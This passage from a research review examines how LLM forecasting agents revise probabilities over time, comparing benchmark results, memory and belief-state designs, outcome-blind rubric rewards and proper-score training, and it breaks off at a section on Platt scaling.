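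In one condition, the models had no search tool and answered from the question and the date alone. In another, they could search 18.8 million news articles, limited to those dated on or before the forecast date, but they started afresh each time, without seeing their earlier forecasts. In the last, they could search and also received a notebook they had written on the previous date.

The table gives average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. A forecast that gives every listed outcome the same probability scores about 0.77.

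| Forecaster | First third of the event | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| Models without search or notebook | About 0.769 | About 0.769 |
| Models with search only | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Models with search and a notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Polymarket price | 0.597 | 0.438 |

All 12 models improved over time when they could search. The models without search also knew the date, so the improvement must have come from the articles rather than the approaching deadline. The market's score improved about two and a half times as much as the agents', though traders may have had information missing from the archive.

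Ye and colleagues then checked whether forecasts improved more when more news had arrived. For each pair of consecutive dates, they counted the new items in the other 11 models' notebooks that were dated within that interval. The Brier scores of search-only agents improved by an average of 0.071 in the quarter of intervals with the most new evidence and 0.007 in the quarter with the least. Forecasts made without search changed little in any quarter.

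Models that recorded more new evidence tended to improve more over an event, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 12 models. Improvement was less closely related to the number of searches, with a correlation of 0.31.

### What the quiet intervals show

When little evidence arrived, scores stayed almost level, as they should. The agents with search only had no earlier forecast to build on, so their scores can't show whether agents drift from day to day. The agents with a notebook could have drifted, but Ye and colleagues report a similar pattern for them. There is therefore no sign that agents with notes generally get worse when news is scarce.

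But this test could easily have missed a slow drift. The quietest quarter of intervals still included some in which the other models had recorded up to about 1.5 new items on average. Ye and colleagues also chose forecast dates on which the market had moved or news volume was high, so the sample has few truly quiet dates. Each event had only three or four forecast dates on average. An agent that overweighted its prior by 2% at each update (α = 1.02 in the earlier model) would move a 70% forecast to just 71% over two or three revisions, but to 99% over 90 revisions.

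The way Ye and colleagues selected events also makes the agents' improvement look somewhat larger. When an event's price had moved little overall, they kept it only if the net movement was toward the outcome that occurred. This left out some cases in which the news pointed the wrong way.

Set beside FutureSim, the results cover all four combinations of news and memory:

| | No earlier forecast or notes | Earlier forecast or notes available |
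|---|---|---|
| No new articles | Forecast-Dojo without search: score stays flat | FutureSim's frozen-news run: score falls below zero |
| New articles | Forecast-Dojo with search only: score improves | Forecast-Dojo with a notebook: score improves |

The top row fits the view that scores worsen because models carry a forecast over from one day to the next. The models without search answered the same questions on successive dates, and their scores did not get worse.

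This doesn't prove that the carried-over forecast caused the drift. A model that starts afresh has nothing to build on, so almost any explanation of the drift would predict that its forecasts stay flat. The frozen-news agent may also have misread the lack of new articles, a mistake that the models without search could not make. The two experiments used different questions, and the frozen-news agent had many more chances to revise. Ye and colleagues could test this by giving agents their notebooks on each new date while keeping the archive fixed at the first date.

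### Updates that are too small

Some studies have found that models revise too little. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduced EvolveCast, a test that pairs Metaculus questions with later news items, for 1,613 pairs in all. Six models forecast each question once without the news and once with it. The test compares the change in each model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast, which serves as the human standard.

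Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' updates were far too small. All six models were further from the community's forecast after seeing the news than before.

The models were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and they gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10. The smallest change they could make was therefore about ten percentage points, even if a headline justified only three. The models did not see their first forecast when they made the second, so anchoring on it can't explain their cautious updates. The test measures how much a headline changes a fresh answer, which is only part of what a forecasting agent does when it revises.

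Another of their results suggests needless revision. The researchers asked models directly whether the news should move a forecast up, down or not at all. When a 7-billion-parameter model saw only the latest news item, it wrongly chose "up" in 221 cases where the community of human forecasters had not changed its forecast. When it saw all the items so far, it did so in 278.

A newer model has made similar mistakes in both directions. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that was asked to forecast whether the European Union would amend its Iran nuclear sanctions again before the end of 2025. The EU had amended them every two or three months that year, and the agent gave a probability of 95%. It had noted that a comprehensive package in September might have reduced the need for further action, but it did not change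 its forecast because of this. A second run also gave 95%, but the EU did not amend the sanctions again that year.

In another case, the Argentine peso had lost 6.5% in five days, and the agent gave an 85% chance that the loss would be at least 8% by the end of the year. The peso rallied after an election, and the loss was about 5%. FutureSearch attributes both errors to too much faith in past patterns, but the peso forecast could equally be an overreaction to the five-day drop. These examples come from a review of failed forecasts, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

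### Updates that are too large

Akke and colleagues, who found that models overreacted to new laboratory results, also varied how much prior knowledge the models could use. Some prompts named the chemicals, others replaced the names with generic labels, and the rest disguised the task completely, with options such as "birch" and "bird". The models overreacted in all three versions and showed no sign of entrenchment in any.

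Akke and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found entrenchment only where models had rich background knowledge and received no data. Their tasks combined background knowledge with a steady supply of data. The frozen-news run is much closer to the conditions in the earlier studies.

The models kept choosing experiments similar to those already listed in the prompt, which the researchers call "context-stickiness". When the researchers removed the list and let the models learn from the data only through a statistical tool, the models explored more widely. Context-stickiness might explain both overreaction and entrenchment in forecasting, though nobody has tested this. A model that relies too heavily on its context would overreact when the context contains fresh results, and might become entrenched when it contains mostly the model's own old notes.

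### How one agent can make all three errors

An agent can underreact to some news, overreact to other news, and still drift when no news arrives. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, β is the weight on new evidence and α is the weight on the earlier belief. Such an agent could have a low β for dull news, a high β for dramatic news, and an α that is always slightly too high.

Suppose α is 1.1, and β is 0.5 for a dry official notice and 1.5 for a dramatic headline. The agent's forecast is 60%. The notice and the headline are each three times as likely to appear if the answer is no as if it is yes, so they are equally informative.

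| What the agent receives | Correct new forecast | This agent's new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The official notice | 33% | 47% |
| The dramatic headline | 33% | 23% |
| Nothing, at one update | 60% | 61% |
| Nothing, at ten updates in a row | 60% | 74% |

This agent would seem to update too little if tested only with official notices, and too much if tested only with dramatic headlines. Neither test would reveal that it drifts, and averaging the results across both kinds of news might make it look well balanced.

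Taking logarithms of the updating rule separates the errors:

new log-odds = α × (old log-odds) + β × log(likelihood ratio)

When there is no evidence, the last term is zero, so a researcher could measure α by running many updates without evidence and finding the slope of the new log-odds against the old. Measuring β would then require evidence of known strength. For example, the agent could receive a report from a source that is right three times out of four whichever answer is true, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If the researcher changed only how dramatic the report sounded, any difference in the agent's response would be due to presentation.

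Real news articles have no known likelihood ratio. EvolveCast uses the human crowd as a standard instead, but crowds can misjudge news too.

Random variation in the forecasts is another obstacle, because it pushes the measured Martingale Score down. Akke and colleagues correct for this by bringing in the reading before today's, which doesn't share today's error. Their corrected slope is

M = Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

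where bₜ is today's reading, bₜ₋₁ is the previous one, and Δbₜ is the change from today's reading to the next. They tried it on a simulated agent that was perfectly rational, with about as much noise as in their real data. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, which would suggest overreaction, while the corrected slope was 0.002. The false effect was nearly as large as the average slope of 0.037 that He and colleagues found for forecasting questions. Noise of this size could therefore hide a real drift of that size.

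### Unsupported changes that outcomes don't reveal

Reading an agent's reasoning can also reveal unjustified revisions. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 full records of agents' searches and reasoning on 30 live Polymarket questions. They found that leading agents often overstated evidence, reasoned illogically, and changed their probabilities without enough support.

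Trajectories with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes cannot reveal errors in the process. This is certainly true of a single outcome. An agent that raises a forecast from 60% to 90% for no reason may appear to have had good judgment if the event happens.

Outcomes over many questions might still reveal more than this comparison suggests. Comparing accuracy can't detect growing confidence in the same answer, but comparing Brier scores could. The sample was also small. Even if half of the 150 trajectories had contained errors and all had been independent, the accuracy gap would have had to be about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. Because the trajectories covered only 30 questions, the real threshold was probably higher.

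The review is the most direct evidence that agents make unsupported changes on live questions. It covers single research sessions, though, so it can't show whether such changes build up over weeks. Agents may also have made some of the changes in response to real but weak evidence.

### Negative scores without any drift

Language models have also had negative skill scores on other benchmarks, but many of those scores come from agents that forecast each question only once or started afresh each time. Drift from one session to the next can't have lowered these agents' scores, so they aren't further examples of the frozen-news result.

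*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* gives an extreme case, in which five models answered 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, once each and without searching. Four scored worse than predicting the base rate would have, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest skill score, −0.80.

Most of GPT-5.2's deficit seems to come from misreading the prompt, which asked for a yes or no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It apparently stated its confidence in its own answer, so the benchmark counted a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

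On that assumption, the published averages would give GPT-5.2 a Brier score of about 0.25 instead of 0.433, and a skill score of about −0.03. The model would still be overconfident, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 65%. Claude Opus 4.5, the only model with a positive skill score, mostly avoided the misunderstanding. It answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 probabilities below 50%. The paper's claim that extended reasoning harms calibration relies heavily on GPT-5.2, so the misunderstanding weakens that claim.

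The other negative scores below depend on the choice of reference. All are calculated from published Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Reference | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on Kalshi questions, no search | Base rate | −0.80 as published, about −0.03 as recalculated |
| gpt-oss-120b in Forecast-Dojo, no search | Equal probabilities | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Forecast-Dojo, search only | Market price | −0.11 |
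| GPT 5.5 on Chai and colleagues' Polymarket questions | Market price | −0.53 |

Without search, four of the 12 models in Forecast-Dojo scored worse than a forecast that gave every outcome equal probability, one of them by only 0.002. No model beat the market in any condition. Yet gpt-oss-120b, the weakest model without search, would have scored +0.10 on FutureSim's scale.

A negative score can result from poor first forecasts, a strong reference or a misread instruction. To detect drift, researchers have to compare an agent's later forecasts with its own first ones, as in the frozen-news run.

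### How good human forecasters revise

Good human forecasters revise often, but that may not mean agents should. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. They measured how often people changed a forecast, how large the changes were, and how often people "confirmed" a forecast by entering the same number again.

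A forecaster who enters 25%, enters 25% again, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has confirmed a forecast once and made two changes averaging 28 points. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while less skilled ones tended to confirm their first judgment or make rare, large changes.

These habits don't show that revising is useful in itself. People who updated often also looked at more information, so their revisions were probably a sign that they were following the news. Those who made small changes did better because their first forecasts were better, and a good first forecast needs less correction. An agent that made frequent small revisions without learning anything new would lack what made the habit useful.

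The finding about confirmations could be especially misleading for agents. Among people in the tournament, entering the same number again was associated with lower accuracy, perhaps because some of them had not checked for news. But an agent whose archive no longer receives new material is correct to enter the same number, because it has no new evidence.

In an experiment described in Scientific American, researchers gave about half of their forecasters, chosen at random, an hour of training. The trained group then made smaller, more frequent updates and was more accurate than the untrained group. This shows that the training worked, but it could also have improved accuracy in ways other than updating, such as by improving first forecasts.

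Whether earlier changes predict later ones distinguishes sound small updates from drift. On a single question, a long series of small rises can be rational, as when a politician keeps avoiding gaffes. Over many questions, a rational forecaster's successive changes should be uncorrelated, while an agent that keeps adding confidence to the same answers will have positively correlated changes. Random noise makes successive changes negatively correlated, because a forecast that is too high by chance tends to produce a rise followed by a fall. A positive correlation would therefore be hard to dismiss as noise, and researchers could look for it before any questions resolve.

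## Remedies in the agent's procedure and memory

Without retraining the model, researchers can change how an agent revises its forecasts by changing its instructions, its notes, or whether it sees its earlier forecasts. Several groups have tested such changes, but apparently never with a frozen archive, so there is only indirect evidence that any of these changes would stop an agent from updating without new evidence.

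### A rule against needless revision

The most direct remedy is in the modified harness that Goel and colleagues built for FutureSim. Its instructions allow an agent to change a forecast only if it finds "SPECIFIC NEW evidence (news, data)". Otherwise, the agent should skip the question rather than forecast it again from scratch.

The harness also changes the agent's day in other ways:

- Each session opens with the agent's score on every question that has just resolved, along with its overall accuracy and average skill score.
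- The instructions rank the open questions. Those that resolve the next day come first, followed by those without a forecast and those with new information in the day's news.
- After every tool call, the agent sees how much of its context budget is left.
- The agent keeps a note on each question and a separate list of up to 500 general lessons, such as rules for calibration.
- When the agent asks to move to the next day, a memory phase begins, in which it records what it has learned. It has to ask again before the calendar advances.
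- The software then clears the agent's context, and the agent knows in advance that this will happen.

The agent still sees its current forecasts and can open a file of everything it submitted on each previous day, so the harness does little to keep it from relying too heavily on those forecasts.

The gains were large for the open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus became significantly more accurate, and their skill scores rose from below zero to above it. GLM and Qwen improved over the simulation only in this harness, while DeepSeek also improved in its standard one. Claude Opus 4.6 was better calibrated in this harness than in Claude Code.

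These results don't show that the rule worked. News arrived every day, so the scores could have risen because the agents made better use of it. Goel and colleagues chose the harness's features by testing an older model on questions from May to August 2025, but they did not report what each feature, including the rule, contributed.

The researchers also had to address the opposite problem, too little revision. Even in the modified harness, they gave the open models extra prompting to keep acting, so the same agents had a rule against needless revision and encouragement to revise.

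GLM 5.1's results in its standard harness show why the encouragement mattered. An agent can avoid overconfidence and still do badly because its forecasts are out of date. GLM 5.1 gave a probability above 0.5 to only 3.7% of its wrong final answers, the lowest rate of the five models, but it still scored poorly. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the model making the fewest updates.

The rule could also cause errors, because it preserves bad forecasts as well as good ones. The experiment in which five models inherited Qwen's poor first forecasts used this harness, so the agents had instructions not to start again without specific new evidence. Some of their apparent anchoring may have come from following this instruction.

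An agent that took the rule literally would also ignore a lack of news, even when it is informative. In the earlier merger example, it would never lower its 30% forecast, however many days passed without news. The agent also has to decide what is new, so it could mistake a reprinted story for a fresh report and raise its forecast while still following the rule.

### Notes help, but not always with the forecast

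Agents' notes can cause overconfidence through self-conditioning, but when Goel and colleagues stopped three models from keeping notes, all three did worse. Agents had been using their notes to store feedback from resolved questions, facts from their searches and summaries of their reasoning.

Notes also often helped agents keep a reasonable forecast after a search returned stale material, instead of moving too far toward a plausible but unsupported alternative. In the frozen-news run, the agent seems to have moved further toward what it already believed. Notes may prevent the first kind of update without new evidence while encouraging this one.

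Forecast-Dojo gives a cleaner comparison, because Ye and colleagues ran all 12 models both with and without a notebook. The notebook holds the agent's current assessment, supporting evidence and open questions. With the notebook, the average Brier score improved for six models and worsened for the other six. The changes ranged from an improvement of 0.014 for MiniMax M2.5 to a worsening of 0.021 for Kimi K2.5. Across all 12 models, the score worsened by about 0.002 on average.

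Even some of the improvements had little to do with judgment. When an agent's report is unusable, the benchmark replaces it with equal probabilities for every outcome, which usually scores badly. With the notebook, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of unusable reports fell from 4.49% to 0.53%. That drop alone would improve its average score by roughly 0.009, close to the actual improvement of 0.008. On forecasts where both versions gave a usable report, the notebook made almost no difference. MiniMax also had fewer unusable reports with the notebook.

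The notebook's clearer benefit was lower cost. It reduced the cost per forecast by 8% to 33% among the five proprietary models, with a median of 24%. GPT 5.5's cost fell from $5.85 to $3.90, with no significant change in its Brier score.

The savings were greatest when little new evidence had appeared since the previous forecast. That is encouraging, because an agent with good notes should need less research when little has changed. But less research doesn't necessarily mean fewer changes to the forecast, and the cost figures don't measure those changes.

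### A belief state that the agent rewrites at every step

Some researchers have replaced free-form notes with a *belief state*, a structured record of the current probabilities, the evidence for them and what remains to be checked. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which answers yes/no questions as follows:

1. The model reads the question and the history of its research so far. If the question comes from a prediction market, the prompt includes the market price.
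2. In a single reply, the model updates its belief state and chooses its next action, such as a search. The belief state contains a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. The model also has to explain any change in its belief.
3. The software carries out the action and adds the belief state and the result to the history.
4. The model repeats this for up to ten steps, or until it submits a forecast.
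5. The system averages the forecasts from five independent runs.

Despite the system's name, the model doesn't apply Bayes' rule. It simply writes a new probability after reading the evidence.

Murphy tested the belief state by removing it and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The scores below are on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 50.

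| Model | Without belief state | Change with belief state (95% interval) | Change on market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) | +5.34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) | +4.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.002) | −0.62 |

The market questions are the most interesting for studying unsupported updates. A forecaster that repeated the market price would have scored 81.5 on them. Without the belief state, all three models scored below that, between 78.9 and 80.4, even though the price was in their prompts. Their research had led them away from a good starting estimate. With the belief state, the two Gemini models scored above 83, but GPT-5.4 still scored below 81.5.

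The belief state also made the Gemini models more consistent. On market questions, the typical spread across Pro's five runs fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0, and Flash's fell from 10.5 to 3.2. GPT-5.4's spread rose slightly. Murphy does not know why the belief state helped only the Gemini models, but suggests it might have led to better search queries.

As in Forecast-Dojo, keeping a record can raise scores just by making an agent more reliable. An earlier test of the belief state with Kimi K2.5 showed large gains, but the model submitted forecasts in 82.4% of its attempts at market questions with the belief state and only 6.2% without it. Failed attempts without the belief state counted as forecasts of 50%, so Murphy left these results out of the comparison.

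### Seven steps without a change

One of Murphy's examples shows an agent holding its forecast steady. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The agent started at 50% and lowered its forecast to 5% after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised its forecast to 65% after finding the presidential order and learning that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed at 65% through the next seven steps, which were inconclusive.

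At the last step, the forecast dropped to 28%, and the answer turned out to be no. Murphy says no new search result caused the drop. The agent had combined two earlier signs that the site used fixed map images, which people would have to edit by hand. This could be a legitimate correction from rethinking old evidence. But the search just before the drop was about the site's maps, and the record lists the fixed images as its finding, so the agent may only have been slow to respond to that result.

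One chosen example can't show how often the belief state keeps forecasts steady. The agent also took only ten steps, while an agent in FutureSim may return to a question on dozens of days.

A separate test compared two versions of the agent on 100 new questions. One kept its full history, while the other kept only the latest belief state, action and result. The second version scored 75.12 on the Brier Index, against 72.72 for the first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Discarding old reasoning did no measurable harm, at least within one short session.

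### A belief state that replaces the search results

Chai and colleagues go further in a system they call Proactive Belief-State Management. The agent searches as usual until it has finished a line of inquiry or its results begin to repeat. It then uses a "fold" tool to write a belief state with four parts:

- the current probabilities, with the conclusions and reasoning behind them
- the evidence, including facts, dates and sources
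- a summary of what it searched for and found, including any contradictions
- a list of what to search for next

The software replaces the old probabilities and to-do list, but it keeps the earlier evidence and search summaries and adds the new ones to them. It then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues with only the question and the belief state. The agent submits a final forecast when it estimates that more research is unlikely to change its forecast much.

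This improved the Brier score of an untrained model, Qwen3.6 35B, from 0.221 to 0.193 on 126 Polymarket questions. The market's score was 0.134. The model picked the right side on 90 questions instead of 88, so most of the improvement probably came from better probabilities. The comparison covers one model and one set of short-term questions, and Chai and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference.

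A structured record does not guarantee that confidence will follow the evidence. The researchers also trained two versions of the model to use the fold tool, and both grew more confident from the first fold to the last on all three benchmarks. Their Brier scores usually improved, but on ForecastBench one version's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

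### What a note has to record

A useful note has to let the agent recognize when later information isn't new. In the earlier Oman example, the agent's shortened note left out that its only evidence was one diplomat's remark. If the note had named the diplomat and the date, the agent could have recognized the remark when another newspaper repeated it.

The fold tool's rules for overwriting would help here, because the agent could rewrite its conclusion as often as it liked while the original entry about one remark stayed in the evidence. The agent could still add the reprint as a second entry and count the same report again, so a note should also record how far each report has already moved the forecast.

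Dated notes also let an agent check its evidence against a question's rules. One of Chai and colleagues' trained models forecast whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a certain week. It found a reported high of $189.33 and gave a probability of 98%. It then learned that only prices after the prediction market's creation counted, and it also saw a market price that favored "no". It eventually lowered its probability to 45%, and the stock did not reach the target in time. A note saying only that the stock had reached $188 would have preserved the mistake, because the model could not have used it to check whether the high counted.

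Notes should also list any deadlines and whether the agent would have heard if the event had happened. Otherwise, the agent can't tell whether a lack of news is evidence that the event hasn't happened or only means that the archive has stopped updating.

### Calculating the update instead of writing it

Another approach is to take the final probability out of the model's hands. Murphy tested a version in which the model judges only the evidence, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

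new log-odds = old log-odds + w × log(likelihood ratio)

Here w is a weight on the evidence, like Augenblick and Rabin's β. This method counts the old log-odds exactly once, so it can't give too much weight to the earlier forecast.

Gemini 3 Flash rates from 0 to 10 how typical the search result would look if the answer were yes, and then how typical it would look if the answer were no. To estimate the likelihood ratio, the software adds 0.5 to each rating and divides the first by the second. Ratings of 8 and 5 give 8.5 / 5.5, or about 1.5.

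Murphy applied several versions of this to the same searches on 80 questions, and compared them with the probabilities the agent had written itself.

| Method | Best weight w | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability, with no updates | none | 63.08 |
| Each search result rated without regard to earlier ones | 0.05 | 63.11 |
| Summaries rated in light of the belief state's evidence and earlier summaries | 0.35 | 65.73 |
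| The model writes the probability itself | none | 70.38 |

Even the best of the calculated versions did much worse than letting the model write its own probability. The calculated versions had an advantage in this comparison, because Murphy chose each weight using the same 80 questions on which they were compared.

The low weights suggest that the ratings exaggerated the evidence. A low weight also limits the damage when several search results repeat one report. The ratings warranted more weight when the model could see what evidence it already had. But the ratings may also have been unreliable, since giving the model the full text of earlier results did not help.

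Calculating the update also doesn't fully prevent a forecast from drifting when there is no news. It stops an agent from counting its earlier forecast twice, but the agent can still count the same article repeatedly. Suppose the model sees the same uninformative article every day and each time rates it 6 if the answer is yes and 5 if it is no. At a weight of 0.35, a 50% forecast would rise to 64% after ten days and to 99% after 88.

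### Starting afresh

Hiding an agent's earlier forecasts prevents it from building on them. When GPT 5.5 forecast each FutureSim question from scratch, a day before it resolved, its accuracy rose from 24.8% to 31.2%, but its skill score did not improve significantly.

The fresh forecasts had about 21 more correct leading answers, so their average probability on the true answer was very likely higher. If it was 3 points higher, the sum of squared probabilities would have had to be 0.06 higher to cancel the gain in the score. The fresh forecasts were therefore probably more concentrated than those of the agent that revised daily.

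Starting from scratch does not correct overconfidence already in a first forecast. The agent that revised daily earned a similar score with fewer right answers, which suggests that its probabilities matched its accuracy better. Seeing an earlier forecast may even help a model choose its probabilities when news is arriving.

Even with a frozen archive, starting afresh should stop errors from building up. An agent that forecast from scratch on day 88 would be about as overconfident as on day 1. But it would lose what it had learned from earlier searches and have to repeat the research.

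Fresh forecasts are also more useful if the system averages them. Murphy shows that the average of several forecasts always has a Brier score at least as good as the average of their individual scores. On the WorldAtlas question, the five runs varied widely and averaged 57%. That average scored 0.32, which was still poor but between 0.03 and 0.04 better than a typical single run. In preliminary tests, a simple average also worked better than having another model read all the runs' reasoning and decide on a forecast.

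An agent with no news to read could use its extra sessions to make independent forecasts instead of revising an earlier one. Averaging these forecasts would reduce random errors, but not a bias they all shared.

### Which remedies act on empty updates

Only three of these changes affect what an agent does when it has learned nothing new. The most direct is the rule in FutureSim's modified harness that the agent should then leave its forecast alone. Starting afresh prevents an agent from adding confidence to its old forecast, and calculating the update prevents it from counting that forecast twice. All three still allow other mistakes, and none has been shown to work in a frozen archive.

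Notebooks and belief states mainly improve research. They can make an update without new evidence easier to recognize, but they don't prevent the agent from making one. The gains from the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster and Proactive Belief-State Management also come from single sessions in which the agent was still finding material, so they provide little evidence about forecasts that an agent revisits for months.

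FutureSim relies on the agent to enforce its rule, but the harness could enforce it instead. Before accepting a revision, the harness could require the agent to name an article it had not used before, a question that had resolved, a deadline that had passed or a specific error in its earlier reasoning. It could then check any article against the sources listed in the agent's notes. This would not catch every reprint, but it would block a revision from an agent that had only reread its own case for Oman.

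## Remedies in training, recalibration and abstention

Rules and notes do not change the model itself. Researchers can instead train a model to revise its forecasts more carefully, or correct its probabilities after it outputs them.

### A reward that ignores the outcome

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If a forecaster's reward were just its score once the outcome is known, training would sometimes reward the unsupported changes described earlier.

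Chai and colleagues therefore trained their two DeepForecaster models on a reward that ignores outcomes. Another language model, GLM-5.2, scores each stretch of research without seeing the answer to the question. Its rubric has five headings: search, evidence, inference, probability and history (the agent's notes). Each has three criteria worth up to 2 points apiece, and the reward is the agent's share of the 30 points. A fatal error, such as a fabricated fact or a distorted note, makes the reward −1.

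One criterion addresses updates without new evidence by scoring whether the size and direction of a change fit what the agent has learned. An agent can earn full marks for keeping its forecast when it finds no reason to revise it, or for a change based on reassessing old sources, but an unsupported change earns zero.

Other criteria address likely causes of drift. The agent should not count related reports as independent support, and its notes should not overstate the evidence. In the earlier Oman example, the judge could have penalized the agent for shortening one diplomat's remark to "diplomatic support".

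But the penalty for an unsupported change is small. Scoring 0 instead of 2 on that criterion lowers the reward by 2/30, or about 0.07, unless the judge also takes points off elsewhere. The judge is also given only one stretch of research and the notes the agent began with. It could catch a sudden 30-point jump in the forecast, but it would probably miss a rise of half a point a day.

### What the rubric training achieved

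Chai and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 4,730 stretches of research that GLM-5.2 had screened for errors. This supervised training improved the Brier score on 126 Polymarket questions from 0.193 to 0.162. Reinforcement learning with the rubric then improved it to 0.147 with PPO and 0.160 with GRPO, both standard algorithms. The market's score of 0.134 was still better than either.

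Most of the improvement therefore came before the rubric training. The PPO version's further gain came from better probabilities, since it picked the right side on 97 questions, one fewer than before. The GRPO version's gain of 0.002 is too small to mean much on 126 questions.

The rubric did not help in every setup. The researchers also trained the model without Proactive Belief-State Management, their system for replacing search results with structured notes, and gave one reward for the whole session. In this setup, PPO worsened the Brier score from the untrained model's 0.221 to about 0.238, while GRPO improved it to about 0.162.

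The trained models made fewer confident mistakes. The untrained model gave its favored side a probability above 80% on 42% of the questions, and was right on 77% of those. The PPO version gave its favored side a probability above 90% on 26 questions, and was right on all of them. That is a small sample, but the model doesn't seem to have gained accuracy at high confidence by becoming less confident overall.

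Chai and colleagues also tracked how the forecasts changed within each session. The table gives Brier scores for the first and last belief states the agent wrote and for the forecast it submitted.

| Version and benchmark | First belief state | Last belief state | Submitted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ForecastBench | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| PPO, Polymarket | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| GRPO, ForecastBench | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.176 |
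| GRPO, Polymarket | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.160 |

On Polymarket, both versions' confidence rose by only 1.6 percentage points while their scores improved by about 0.03. On ForecastBench, as mentioned earlier, the GRPO version's confidence rose by about 5 points while its score worsened slightly. Its submitted forecasts recovered the loss but scored no better than its first belief states.

The GRPO result shows that a model can grow more confident without becoming more accurate, even after training that penalizes unsupported changes. But the agents kept searching between belief states, so this isn't an example of updating without new evidence. New evidence can justify very large changes. The GRPO version first gave a 4% chance that the word "leprechaun" would be spoken in a television episode. It raised its forecast to 95% after finding that a central character was half leprechaun and that the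 market price for "yes" was high, and the word was spoken.

The 0.007 decline on ForecastBench could also be due to chance. An agent that writes roughly four belief states in one session has far fewer opportunities to drift than one that returns to a question repeatedly over three months.

### Training on a proper score

The rubric rewards good reasons, but a model can give plausible reasons and still assign probabilities that are too high. Training on a proper score addresses this by rewarding the model for stating its actual probability of being right.

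Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and its confidence q, and used the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This equals FutureSim's score for a forecast that names one answer, so the model does best by stating the answer's true chance of being correct, p. That earns p² on average, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. Ordinary training rewards only c, so its expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states.

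Without the first c in the formula, a model could earn the best possible reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, it could still gain by doing this even if c were included, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model would often lack information.

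| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Trained on the combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained on correctness alone only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34 when prompted to analyze its uncertainty, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt. On unfamiliar tests, though, the model trained with the combined reward still had a large error of 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

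Several of the researchers who later built FutureSim applied a similar reward to forecasting. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3 8B on about 52,000 questions written from news articles. They compared three rewards:

- Rewarding accuracy alone produced a negative average score, worse than stating zero confidence every time.
- The reward used by Damani and colleagues improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its attempts.
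- Adding a further point for a correct answer cut the "Unknown" rate to about 4%. Accuracy improved further, and the score was at least as good.

The second reward gave the model little incentive to guess, because an answer with a 10% chance of being correct earns only 0.1², or 0.01, on average. The extra point for a correct answer raises that average to 0.11 without changing which stated confidence earns the highest average reward.

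Training can also raise a negative score above zero. In one comparison by Chandak and colleagues, training the model on 20,000 open-ended questions raised its accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% and its average score from −0.009 to 0.086.

These experiments score one forecast per question, and the model never sees its earlier forecasts. Better first forecasts would let an agent drift further before its score turns negative, but would not stop the drift.

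Scoring every revision would discourage drift in principle, but the signal would be very weak. Suppose an agent correctly gives an answer a 30% probability, then raises it to 32% for no reason. The change worsens its average score by 0.0004. On any one question, its score improves by 0.028 if the answer turns out to be right and worsens by 0.012 if it is wrong. Detecting such a small average loss in training would take thousands of questions. A judge reading the agent's reasoning might see at once that the change had no basis, if the judge noticed such a small change.

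### Correcting the final numbers

Platt scaling corrects a model's probabilities using its record on past questions. It needs no further training of the model. Murphy tested it on the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, using the standard formula:

corrected log-odds = a × (reported log-odds) + b

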